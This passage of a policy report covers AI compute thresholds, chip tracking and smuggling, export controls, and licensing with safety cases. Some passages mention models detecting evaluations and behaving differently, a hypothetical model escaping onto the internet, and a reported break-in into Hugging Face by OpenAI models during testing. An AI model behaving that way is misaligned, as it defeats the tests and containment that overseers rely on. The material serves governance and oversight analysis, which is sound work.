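|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Presumed systemic risk above 10^25 | 29 days |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Frontier model above 10^26 | 289 days |
| *An International Agreement* | Monitoring from 10^22, ban from 10^24 | 42 minutes; 2.9 days |
| *Toward a Global Regime* | Ban from 10^25 | 29 days |
| *A Narrow Path* | Licence from 10^25, ban from 10^27 | 29 days; 7.9 years |
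| *Keep the Future Human* | Registration from 10^25, ban from 10^27 | 29 days; 7.9 years |

The strictest ban sets its limit on training compute a thousand times lower than the loosest. A limit of 10^24 operations would forbid repeating the training of Llama 3 405B, a model released in 2024, while a limit of 10^27 would allow a run 26 times as large as Llama's. The gap reflects a disagreement about whether the danger lies just ahead or existing methods could already produce it.

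Compute is also a "somewhat blunt tool", as Aguirre puts it, because it is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. A compute threshold can therefore cover a wasteful developer's mediocre model and miss an efficient developer's dangerous one.

### Which computation counts

After pre-training, the main training run, developers improve a model with fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) and reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a task. California and New York count this later computation toward their thresholds of 10^26 FLOP, so developers have to keep a running total after pre-training ends. For example, if pre-training takes 7 × 10^25 FLOP and reinforcement learning adds 4 × 10^25, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model exceeds the threshold. If only pre-training counted, the model would be 30% below the threshold, even though much of its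 ability might come from the later stage.

The rules also have to cover data that AI models generate. Under the European Commission's guidelines, if a developer privately generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the computation for all 100 counts. Safety tests and failed experiments do not count, and in distillation, where a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs, neither does the larger model's training.

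That last exclusion can make a big difference. Suppose a parent model took 10^26 FLOP to train, and a student took 5 × 10^24, including the generation of its training text. By the Commission's method, the student is at half the EU threshold. Aguirre would add the parent's training, for a total of 1.05 × 10^26, more than ten times the threshold. Aguirre's method better shows where the student's ability came from, but it requires reliable records of every parent, including other companies' models.

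New York's law originally had a simpler test, which covered distilled models if their compute cost more than $5 million, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, the student in this example would cost about $7 million and would have been covered, but the amended law omits the clause.

Under the EU guidelines, someone who improves another developer's model normally takes on a developer's duties only after using more than a third of the original training compute, as Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains. If the original figure is unknown and the model poses systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. *An International Agreement* would ban additional training above 10^23, a limit about 33 times lower. The lower limit makes sense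 if a small amount of well-chosen training can give a model a dangerous ability, but it would cover far more people.

Heavy inference is harder to cover with a compute limit. Aguirre proposes capping the total computation behind an output, including the model's training, at 10^27 FLOP, and the speed at which a system runs at 10^20 FLOP a second. The speed cap corresponds to about 250,000 H100s at the useful rate above. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it reasons for an hour on 1,000 chips. That hour adds about 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP, a negligible part of the total cap, and uses 1/250 of the permitted speed. Neither cap would stop the model unless its training had already used nearly all of the 10^27 FLOP. If inference supplies much of a model's capability, regulators need either a lower training threshold or a direct measure of what the model can do with that much computation.

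### The size of the data centre

Regulators can instead limit the number of chips in one place or their combined speed. Such a limit applies to what a developer *could* train, so an authority can enforce it before training starts. Outsiders can also check it to some extent. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts and find that satellites can reliably spot data centres above this size.

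*An International Agreement* would require monitoring of any cluster larger than 16 H100s, the lowest size threshold in the treaty proposals. At the useful rate given above, 16 chips would take 18 days to reach that proposal's monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP and almost five years to reach its ban at 10^24 FLOP. A small unmonitored cluster is therefore a minor concern under that plan, unless its owner can link it to many others.

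Aguirre's corresponding threshold is 10^18 FLOP a second, or roughly 1,000 H100s at peak speed. Hardware above that threshold would need regular permission to keep computing. A developer with a cluster just below this size could still reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by training for about 289 days.

It is hard to tell from a data centre's size what it is used for. A large one may be used only to answer customers' questions with an old model, while a developer might train a new model across several rented sites that each fall below the limit. A fixed limit on computing speed will also cover smaller and smaller clusters as chips get faster, and Aguirre expects that it might eventually apply to individual chips.

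### Measured capability

The main concern is what a model can do, so the obvious test is to measure its capabilities directly. In principle, the EU does this. Its legal category covers models whose capabilities "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", and a model above the compute threshold is only presumed to belong there. The developer can argue that its model is less capable and submit benchmark results as evidence, but it bears the burden of proof and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it finds equivalent capabilities or impact.

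Either the developer or an outside tester can run capability tests, though outsiders need access to the model. The tests measure only the capabilities that testers can elicit, and someone with better tools may later elicit more. Some models can also detect when they are being tested and may behave differently, so failing to find a dangerous capability is weaker evidence than finding one.

The bigger drawback is that a full test can only happen once the model is finished, when staff can already use it and thieves can try to steal it. *How to not build AGI* warns of enormous pressure to use a system after so much money has been spent on it, and calls building first and judging safety afterwards "a dangerous road".

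Developers can get earlier warning by testing checkpoints during training or by extrapolating from smaller models, and the Commission accepts such forecasts as evidence when a developer contests its classification. But a forecast could miss an ability that appears suddenly, and a model that fails a dangerous task at one checkpoint may pass it after another week of training. It therefore makes sense to decide which developers must test based on how much compute they use, and then to limit further development based on the capabilities the tests find.

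The EU compares models with "the most advanced models", and the Commission expects the required level to rise over time. A model could therefore drop out of the category because rivals had overtaken it, even if it was no less dangerous than before.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre would also classify systems by type. In *Keep the Future Human* the greatest danger comes from systems that combine three properties:

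- **Autonomy** is the ability to carry out tasks with many steps, or complex actions in the real world, without much human oversight. Self-driving cars have it.
- **Generality** means a wide range of uses and the ability to learn tasks outside the model's specific training. GPT-4 has it.
- **Intelligence** here means performance at the level of human experts on the tasks a system does best. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has it.

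The rules would be stricter for systems with more of these properties. A system that has all three and also exceeds a compute cap would be illegal unless governments agreed to lift the cap. Aguirre calls the permitted alternatives "Tool AI" and accepts that they can still do harm. Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future* compares a tool to a chainsaw, which is dangerous in some hands, and contrasts it with a pet tiger.

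A regulator could apply the generality part of this test to a written plan, since a developer knows beforehand whether it is building a protein model or a general assistant. Judging autonomy and intelligence requires access to the working system, and reasonable examiners could disagree. Autonomy is especially hard to judge because a short program can turn a model that only answers questions into one that acts. Aguirre therefore includes systems that someone could "easily" make autonomous, which may cover nearly every capable general model.

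The test has also become less useful for distinguishing between frontier models. In his examples, Aguirre classed GPT-4 as neither autonomous nor expert. GPT-6 Astra, which can work alone for hours and does expert-level work in some fields, probably has all three properties, and so do its main rivals.

A test of generality remains useful for exempting harmless narrow models. The EU guidelines exempt a weather model or a chess program trained with 10^24 FLOP, even though 10^23 FLOP usually indicates a general-purpose model. But narrow models can also be dangerous. A model trained solely to design pathogens would fall outside California's definition of a frontier model, however much compute was used, because that definition requires a broad data set and general output.

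### Revenue and spending

California and New York combine their compute threshold with a revenue threshold, which spares small firms the heavier duties. A "large frontier developer" has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP, and its corporate group had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Auditors and tax authorities can check revenue before a project begins, without access to any model.

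A revenue threshold measures how well a company can afford to comply rather than how dangerous its work is. A new laboratory with $5 billion from investors and no customers would count as small, as would a secretive project whose owner did not intend to sell anything.

Spending on compute reflects AI development more closely than revenue does. New York's original test for a large developer was $100 million in total compute costs, but an amendment replaced it with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. New York exempts accredited universities in the state when they do academic research.

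When a threshold is based on spending, the models it covers change as prices change. According to a California State Assembly analysis, SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations to train and cost more than $100 million at market prices. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million H100-hours, which cost $139 million at $2 an hour. If the price fell below $1.44 an hour, the same run would no longer be covered, although the model would be just as capable.

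### Reviewing the threshold

People who agree that a threshold is out of date may want to move it in opposite directions. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted the EU to raise its threshold to lighten the burden on local firms. By the following April, tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 within months and the Commission had still not committed to a change, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) lists a review of the threshold among that year's priorities.

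A threshold of 10^25 is now too low to identify only the most advanced models, which is the purpose the EU's definition implies. A threshold meant to cover every model above a fixed level of danger should fall over time as algorithms improve. California's legislature recognised this problem in SB 53, which includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may come to pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. A government that wants to do both will probably need two thresholds.

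Who can change a threshold matters as much as how often it is reviewed. The Commission can amend the EU's threshold without new legislation. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend changes by 1 January 2027 and yearly after that, but the legislature has to act on them. The department must consider whether a definition is simple, whether developers can tell in advance that it applies to them, and whether outsiders can verify it. New York's yearly reports, which may recommend changes, start in 2028. Aguirre would let an international agency lower the cap as algorithms improve, or raise it if developers can prove that larger systems are safe.

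A threshold is probably too high if models below it match the dangerous abilities of models above it, or if serious incidents involve developers who never had to report. It may also be too high if many training runs fall just under it, particularly if developers are moving work into distillation or other computation that does not count. A threshold is probably too low if officials receive more reports than they can read, if most of the models they examine are years behind the best, or if universities and small firms abandon harmless projects to avoid the rules.

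The EU's procedures could supply some evidence of how well a compute threshold identifies the most advanced models. The threshold has raised a false alarm when the Commission accepts that a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations is not among the most advanced, and it has missed a model when the Commission designates one below that line. These decisions will undercount misses, because developers have good reason to contest false alarms but little reason to report misses. To correct for that, the Commission would itself have to test a sample of models below the threshold.

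## Tracking AI chips and finding hidden data centres

An authority can do little to enforce a limit on computing power unless it knows where that computing power is. Chips are the easiest AI input to control because inspectors can count them and few firms can make them.

In a July 2026 paper surveying ways to enforce limits on AI hardware, Koopmanschap and Barten use an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Governments register far more cars than that, but chips are harder to track because they can run for years in a windowless building, while cars have to appear on public roads.

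### From ASML's machines to the data centre

The supply chain begins with ASML, a Dutch company and the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. A government can block the sale of chipmaking machines or forbid engineers to service machines already sold. Such bans are expensive for the seller. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue this year, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

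The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic, the part of an AI chip that does the arithmetic. TSMC can count every chip it makes, but a front company could still order chips for a forbidden buyer. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, published *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which set out extra checks for chip factories and for the firms that package and test chips. A stricter rule has been in force since 19 November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that chip factories and packaging and testing firms now need a licence to hand over certain advanced chips anywhere in the world, unless the bureau recognises the chip's designer as approved or authorised.

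An AI chip's logic circuits are useless for AI without high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked beside them and feeds them data. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make this memory, so cutting off the supply is another way to stop a country that is building its own chips. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that China's Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory, its share could be around 1% by 2028.

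TSMC also dominates the advanced packaging that joins logic and memory. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* treats logic, memory and packaging as separate constraints because two chips can need very different amounts of each. An inspector can check the three totals against one another. If a packaging plant takes in enough memory for 120,000 chips of a known design but reports making 100,000, the difference needs to be explained.

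Server makers then build the chips into racks, which pass through distributors and cloud companies to data centres. The chips become harder to control at this stage because they go from a few suppliers to many buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that earlier in the supply chain, governments could in the worst case halt production altogether. They think a secret factory for frontier chips is infeasible today because it would have to be so large and complex.

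### Old chips and new chips

A full tracking system has five steps:

1. Owners register the chips they already have.
2. Manufacturers record each new chip, and an authority follows it through packaging to the data centre where it will run.
3. Governments refuse exports to places where nobody will monitor the chips.
4. Owners prove from time to time that the chips are still where they should be.
5. Inspectors and intelligence agencies search for chips that nobody declared.

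Even if all five work, someone still has to check what the registered chips are computing. Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals for international agreements and found that most of the effort goes into this later step, with less attention to how chips escape registration or how to find the ones that do.

Barnett thinks tracking new chips is considerably easier than tracking chips already sold. New chips come from a handful of factories, while smuggled ones may leave no formal records. A government that expects a ban may also stockpile chips, or refuse to register those in military data centres. Even a government that has registered all its chips has to convince its rivals that it has done so.

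An authority could begin with new chips alone, which would put the burden on a few manufacturers, or demand a complete register at once, which would cover everything but would also apply to universities and small firms. The industry's growth is a reason to start with new chips rather than wait. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, down from roughly sixfold growth in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

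Epoch AI's *AI chips* also reports that total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If it keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, chips sold after a register starts would make up 60% of the world's AI compute after one year and 84% after two. But the older chips would still exist, and even a small share of them could be enough for a secret training run. At this pace, each year of delay in starting the register would also multiply the unregistered compute by about 2.5.

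Registering most of the existing stock should not be hard either. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and about 72% of the compute added since 2022 has gone to the United States, compared with 10% to China. The rest will be harder to register. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to a company that owned them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China and about 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

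Ownership records also reveal little about who uses the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they train on, so a useful register would have to list renters as well as owners.

### Verifying where a chip is

The simplest way to check that an exported chip hasn't been moved is to send someone to look at it. But visits are slow, and an owner who knows the date can borrow chips for the day. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes an automatic method that works because modern AI chips can prove their identity cryptographically. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures how long the exchange took.

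A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a valid reply from a chip within 5 milliseconds, the signal took at most 2.5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is no more than 500 kilometres away. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away, would take at least 25 milliseconds. Someone trying to cheat could delay a chip's reply to make it seem further away, but couldn't make a distant chip seem near. The test can distinguish Malaysia from China, but not one warehouse from the next.

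The method can still fail. Someone who extracted a chip's secret key could put it in another device near the server, and that device would respond in the chip's place while the chip was in another country. Someone could also tamper with the server. More simply, the owner could disconnect the chip, and a chip that never responds looks the same whether it has broken down or is running in secret. A failure to respond therefore has to trigger an inspection, or smugglers will just disconnect their chips. Older chips may lack a dependable identity feature. The warning signs would be groups of chips that stop responding soon after delivery, responses that suddenly slow down, or one identity responding from two places.

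Even perfect location checks would not reveal who is using a chip. A chip can stay in Malaysia, where it is licensed to be, while a developer in China trains models on it over the internet.

### How analysts find a data centre

Analysts can find a large data centre with little more than news reports, public records and satellite pictures. Epoch AI looks for three features that together distinguish AI data centres from warehouses and factories: cooling equipment outside the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. Diesel generators pollute the air, so their owners usually need a permit, and many local governments publish these permits online. Epoch also estimates a site's power from its cooling fans. At a Google building in Omaha, it counted seven cooling towers and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in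 a permit.

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch had identified facilities housing 15% of the 20.2 million chips. On 3 December 2026, Epoch itself put the figure at 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the first is a share of chips and the second a share of computing power. The catalogue has certainly grown, however, and Epoch AI's *Data centers* lists 96 sites with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of computing equipment. Most of the missing capacity is probably not deliberately hidden, since Epoch concentrates on large sites, mainly in the United States. A government that can legally demand records should find more of it.

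Smaller sites are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit for satellite detection at 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, mostly because of cooling. Cooling towers only make economic sense above 5 to 10 megawatts, and they look odd on a small building. About 2,000 square metres is enough for 10,000 H100s, and only 3% of US commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones.

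| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling seen from outside | What it resembles | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant | Few buildings of its size | 2.9 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Almost any business; fits in a 12-metre container | 289 days |

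Electricity records are of limited help in finding hidden data centres. A 10-megawatt data centre draws power steadily day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. The United States alone has at least 137 such mines. At a tenth of a megawatt, there are 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide and far more ordinary businesses that use similar amounts of electricity. Spying on internet traffic is little better, because the chips in a training cluster exchange most of their data inside the building. Sensors that detect vibration from fans and compressors have to be close to the site, so inspectors can use them to confirm a suspicion but not to search a whole country.

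The evidence for the satellite result is also limited, because it comes from one open study. The study's classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that size. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller ones. But Epoch reports that Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of AI chips with no obvious cooling fans outside, which suggests that even a large site can sometimes be hard to spot. Epoch expects such designs to become less viable as chips are packed more densely.

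### Why the search for hidden sites fails first

As AI gets cheaper to build, a developer needs fewer chips to break a limit. Koopmanschap and Barten call the size at which a control stops working its "enforcement breaking point". They compare three tasks: keeping registered chips within the rules, stopping new chips from escaping registration, and finding hidden ones.

Monitoring known chips and tracking new ones both become more expensive as the number of chips needed for a violation falls, but neither stops working at any particular number. Inspectors can still monitor each chip individually whether a violation takes 100,000 chips or 100, and as a last resort they can cut the power to the building. New chips still come from the same few factories. Searching for hidden data centres is different because the authority has to pick out a building it does not know about. A smaller data centre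 looks more like other buildings, has more buildings it could be confused with, and employs fewer people who might reveal it.

The lower a treaty sets its compute limit, the smaller the secret data centre that could break it. Under the loosest proposed ban, at 10^27 FLOP, a secret site of 10,000 H100s would need almost eight years to exceed the limit, so anyone seriously trying to cheat would have to build a far larger site, which would be easier to spot. Under the strictest, at 10^24 FLOP, a site of 1,000 H100s could exceed the limit in a month, and satellites would probably miss it. A strict treaty therefore has to rely mainly on a good register of chips. If the register records every new chip, the search for hidden sites only has to succeed once, for the chips that existed when the treaty began.

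Better hardware also shrinks the building needed for a given amount of compute. At OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch's figures imply about 1,240 H100-equivalents per megawatt of computing equipment. The satellite detection limit is in megawatts, so each generation of more efficient chips raises the amount of compute that fits below it.

All this assumes that nobody is trying to hide a data centre. A government that wanted to could generate its own electricity, disguise the cooling or build underground. Koopmanschap and Barten think hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but they cannot rule out secret sites of between 10,000 and 100,000. About a million chips have no known owner, which gives only a loose upper limit on the size of the largest secret site.

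People may then be more useful than satellites. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that the Senate has passed a bill that would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines collected in successful smuggling cases. The bureau would have to open a formal investigation of any credible tip within 60 days. A similar reward could tempt an electrician or a network engineer to report an undeclared data centre, at least in a country where reporting is safe.

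### US export controls as a test

Since October 2022, the United States has tried to keep advanced AI chips out of China. No government has tried to register every AI chip, so this effort is the best available test of whether a determined state can control where chips go.

The rules have changed direction several times. The Biden administration tightened them in October 2023 and issued a worldwide licensing system, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025. The Trump administration declined to enforce that system and formally rescinded it in November 2026. In April 2025 the Trump administration also required licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to satisfy the earlier rules, but it lifted the restriction that July. China then restricted H20 imports.

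In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review from 15 January. Sellers must certify that American customers will not face delays and that shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half of what they ship to US customers. A US laboratory must test samples from each shipment. IFP, an American policy institute, found that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters in December 2025 still mainly used Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H200.

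By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since stopped sending H200s to China. Eastland reports that Nvidia still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips sold to the region in the three months to October. If the approved chips had arrived, they would probably have provided more computing power than smugglers are thought to have delivered in total by the end of 2025.

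The November 2026 rule addresses a gap left by location checks. Exporters now need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it provides remote computing above a set limit to companies headquartered in China. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", equivalent to about 760 H100s. This measure combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. Linked data centres count as one, so a company cannot avoid the limit by splitting its chips between buildings. If a foreign data centre refuses to provide enough information about its customers, the exporter is presumed to know that the data centre exceeds the limit. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and several other countries, with exceptions for some buyers.

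### How many chips got through

Smugglers usually work through a third country such as Malaysia. A shell company or distributor buys chips there legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Erich Grunewald, a researcher who studies the trade, told Transformer that shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000.

The fullest estimate, from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled to China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That was about a third of China's computing power but only 3% of the world's, and about as much as xAI, a leading American developer, had at the time. A control system could therefore track 97% of the world's chips and still miss enough to supply a frontier laboratory.

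Epoch estimated the figure in two ways. First, it added up alleged cases of chips leaving legitimate channels, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. This gave a median of about 530,000. Second, it estimated the size of the black market inside China from the number of sellers and how much each sold, which gave about 700,000. The biggest uncertainty is what share of smuggling is discovered. Epoch puts this between 10% and 80%, and its central guess of 25% relies on evidence about tax evasion and corporate fraud.

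Other estimates are lower but overlap with it. Grunewald and Fist (2025) examine the same trade in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Epoch gives their estimate for 2024 as 140,000 chips, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. The agreement is less reassuring because ChinaTalk started from Grunewald and Fist's figure and Epoch borrowed part of their method.

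Trade statistics offer a more independent check, because anyone can compare them without access to a data centre. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though it does not prove smuggling, since countries' trade figures often disagree.

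The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company, shows how an inventory can expose missing chips. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The location of the other 50,000 is disputed, and Epoch allows that none may have gone to China. Commerce Department agents investigated for months before the case passed to the Justice Department in late 2025. The Commerce Department did not put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist until 23 November 2026, almost a year later.

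The largest prosecution began in March 2026, when the Justice Department charged three people connected to the American server maker Super Micro Computer. According to the Washington research institute FDD (2026), they are accused of conspiring to ship $2.5 billion worth of servers to Chinese customers in 2024 and 2025. Super Micro was not a defendant, and the charges are unproven. An earlier indictment, in November 2025, accused three Chinese nationals of sending chips through Thailand and Malaysia (Asianet Newsable, *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*). Completed cases are much smaller. In one that ended in a plea deal, 1,776 chips are believed to have reached China.

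Prosecutions usually come after the chips have gone. They can reveal a smuggler's earlier shipments and deter other smugglers, but they don't bring back chips that are already in a Chinese data centre. Late detection still has some value for export controls, which aim to slow a rival down, but it may have none for a ban on dangerous training runs, because a few months with the chips could be enough to complete one.

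### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring earlier warning when AI chips are diverted. Under the Chip Security Act, the Commerce Department would have to require a tracking mechanism on exported advanced chips, and chipmakers would have to report suspected diversions. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Act in March 2026. In early December, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The Act had not become law by 5 December, but it very likely will.

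Congress is considering two related bills alongside it. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress a larger role in reviewing changes to export rules, as The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* explains. The Match Act would press allies to restrict chipmaking equipment, though negotiators have softened it so that companies such as ASML could still service restricted machines with American permission.

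The Chip Security Act's tracking requirement is looser than the Act's name suggests. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, reads the March text as allowing several mechanisms, including location checks by signal and "periodic" audits at the buyer's site. Rehman objects that a predictable visit gives the owner time to move incriminating equipment. The Commerce Department would have up to a year to impose the requirement. At the present rate of growth, the chips sold during that year would have more computing power than all those sold before it.

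Nvidia and other companies had argued that tracking chips was untested and might be technically infeasible. On 30 November 2026, days before its chief executive faced questions in the Senate, Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of processors for government audits. This makes it harder to argue that tracking is infeasible, but it also means Nvidia runs the system meant to catch its own customers.

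America's experience with chip export controls is an imperfect guide to how a treaty would work. Selling these chips is legal in China, so smugglers have to deceive only one side, and most chips carried no tracking. If both governments wanted the controls to work, far fewer chips would probably leak. But a government that wanted to cheat could protect and fund the smugglers and hide the data centre, which is more help than relabelling firms in Malaysia have had.

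## Licensing developers and stopping unsafe projects

With a chip register, an authority can learn that a company is running 100,000 chips in one place. Somebody still has to decide whether the company may train its next model on them, and be able to stop it if the answer is no. Under a licensing system, a developer may not start a project until an authority approves it. Most AI rules now in force instead let a developer go ahead unless an authority steps in.

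OpenAI openly advocated licences for powerful frontier models around the time of the first AI Safety Summit in 2023, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. Policy then moved towards safety frameworks, which are companies' own published plans for handling dangerous capabilities. Licensing came back in 2026 through bills in Congress and government pressure on two American companies.

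### From application to suspension

Regulators of medicines, aircraft and nuclear plants use versions of the same procedure. For a frontier model it would have six steps:

1. The developer applies, stating what it wants to train, on which chips, for what purpose and how it will protect the weights.
2. It submits evidence that the project is acceptably safe. Before training, this means forecasts and results from smaller models. Later it includes tests of the model itself.
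3. The authority checks the evidence, ideally with tests of its own, and approves the project, refuses it or asks for more.
4. An approval carries conditions, such as a maximum size for the training run or a pause for tests at agreed checkpoints.
5. Inspectors check that the developer keeps to the conditions.
6. If the developer breaks them, or a new danger appears, the authority suspends the licence. The developer must stop until it fixes the problem or wins an appeal.

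A government can license the company as well as the project. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes Jayapal's framework, which is modelled on the oversight of national banks. AI companies worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, and smaller ones would need one from a new federal authority. Executives would certify safety and compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. Licensing the company lets officials consider things that model tests can't reveal, such as whether managers overrule their safety staff. But the charters would last ten years, and a company chartered in 2016 would have received its charter before the design behind today's language models was published. Jayapal would therefore also require federal approval of each high-risk system. The framework does not define "AI company",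 and Jayapal has not yet turned it into a bill.

A government could go further and make AI research secret, as the US Atomic Energy Act does with sensitive nuclear research. In the United States, that would conflict with constitutional protection of free speech, which clearly covers research papers. A licence to run a training job is easier to defend in court because it mainly restricts what a company does with its machines.

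### When a developer should need approval

| Approval needed before | Evidence available | What a refusal prevents | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying or renting compute | Plans for use and security | The capacity for a large run | Chips serve many purposes, and existing owners need not ask |
| Starting training | Design, size of run, forecasts | The model's existence | Forecasts can be badly wrong |
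| Internal use | Tests of the finished model | Use by staff, including to build a successor | The weights already exist |
| Release | Full tests and experience inside the company | Public access | The model may have run internally for months |

The evidence is better at each later stage, but a refusal prevents less harm. Approval before release is early enough to address misuse by customers, but too late to prevent theft of the weights or a model's escape from the laboratory. Buchanan's *AI Legislative Status* notes that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. A rule about releases would not have prevented the break-in.

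Barnett considers it almost impossible to reverse the creation of a model that nobody should have made, so the best protection is to require approval before training. However, officials know the least about a model at that stage.

An authority can reduce this problem by approving a project in stages. It could approve training up to a set amount of compute, test the checkpoint, and then decide whether the run may continue. At the illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour used earlier, 100,000 idle H100s cost $4.8 million a day, so a two-week stop would cost about $67 million. The developer could reduce the loss by using the chips for other work, such as answering customers' questions with an older model.

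### Safety cases and the burden of proof

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The developer writes it, and the authority looks for flaws in it. The developer must explain why passing the tests is enough to show that the system is acceptably safe, whereas a checklist only shows which tests the developer ran.

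Suppose a developer wants its staff to use a new model for programming, and has to argue that the model will not escape onto the internet. It could argue that the model lacks the skill, by showing that the model fails at tasks easier than a real escape. It could argue that safeguards would stop the model, by showing that expert attackers failed to get past them. Or it could argue that the model would not try, using evidence from the model's training, behaviour and internal workings.

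The easiest of these claims to support is that a model lacks the skill to cause harm, but it gets harder to argue as models improve. The claim that a model would not try to cause harm is harder to support because some models can detect when people are testing them. Developers of strong models therefore have to rely heavily on safeguards, and the evidence that those safeguards work depends on the skill of the testers who tried to break them.

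Even a long series of successful tests proves fairly little. If a model does nothing dangerous in 3,000 independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate in such trials is below about 0.1%. (At a failure rate of 0.1%, the chance of seeing no failures is 0.999^3,000, or about 5%.) At that rate, a model that does a million tasks a day could fail at 1,000 of them. The trials also cover only the situations the testers thought of.

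Britain has used safety cases for decades. It began to require them from offshore oil operators after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. But safety cases can turn into paperwork. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that the people who wrote its safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. An AI regulator should be suspicious if safety cases never cause a developer to change its plans.

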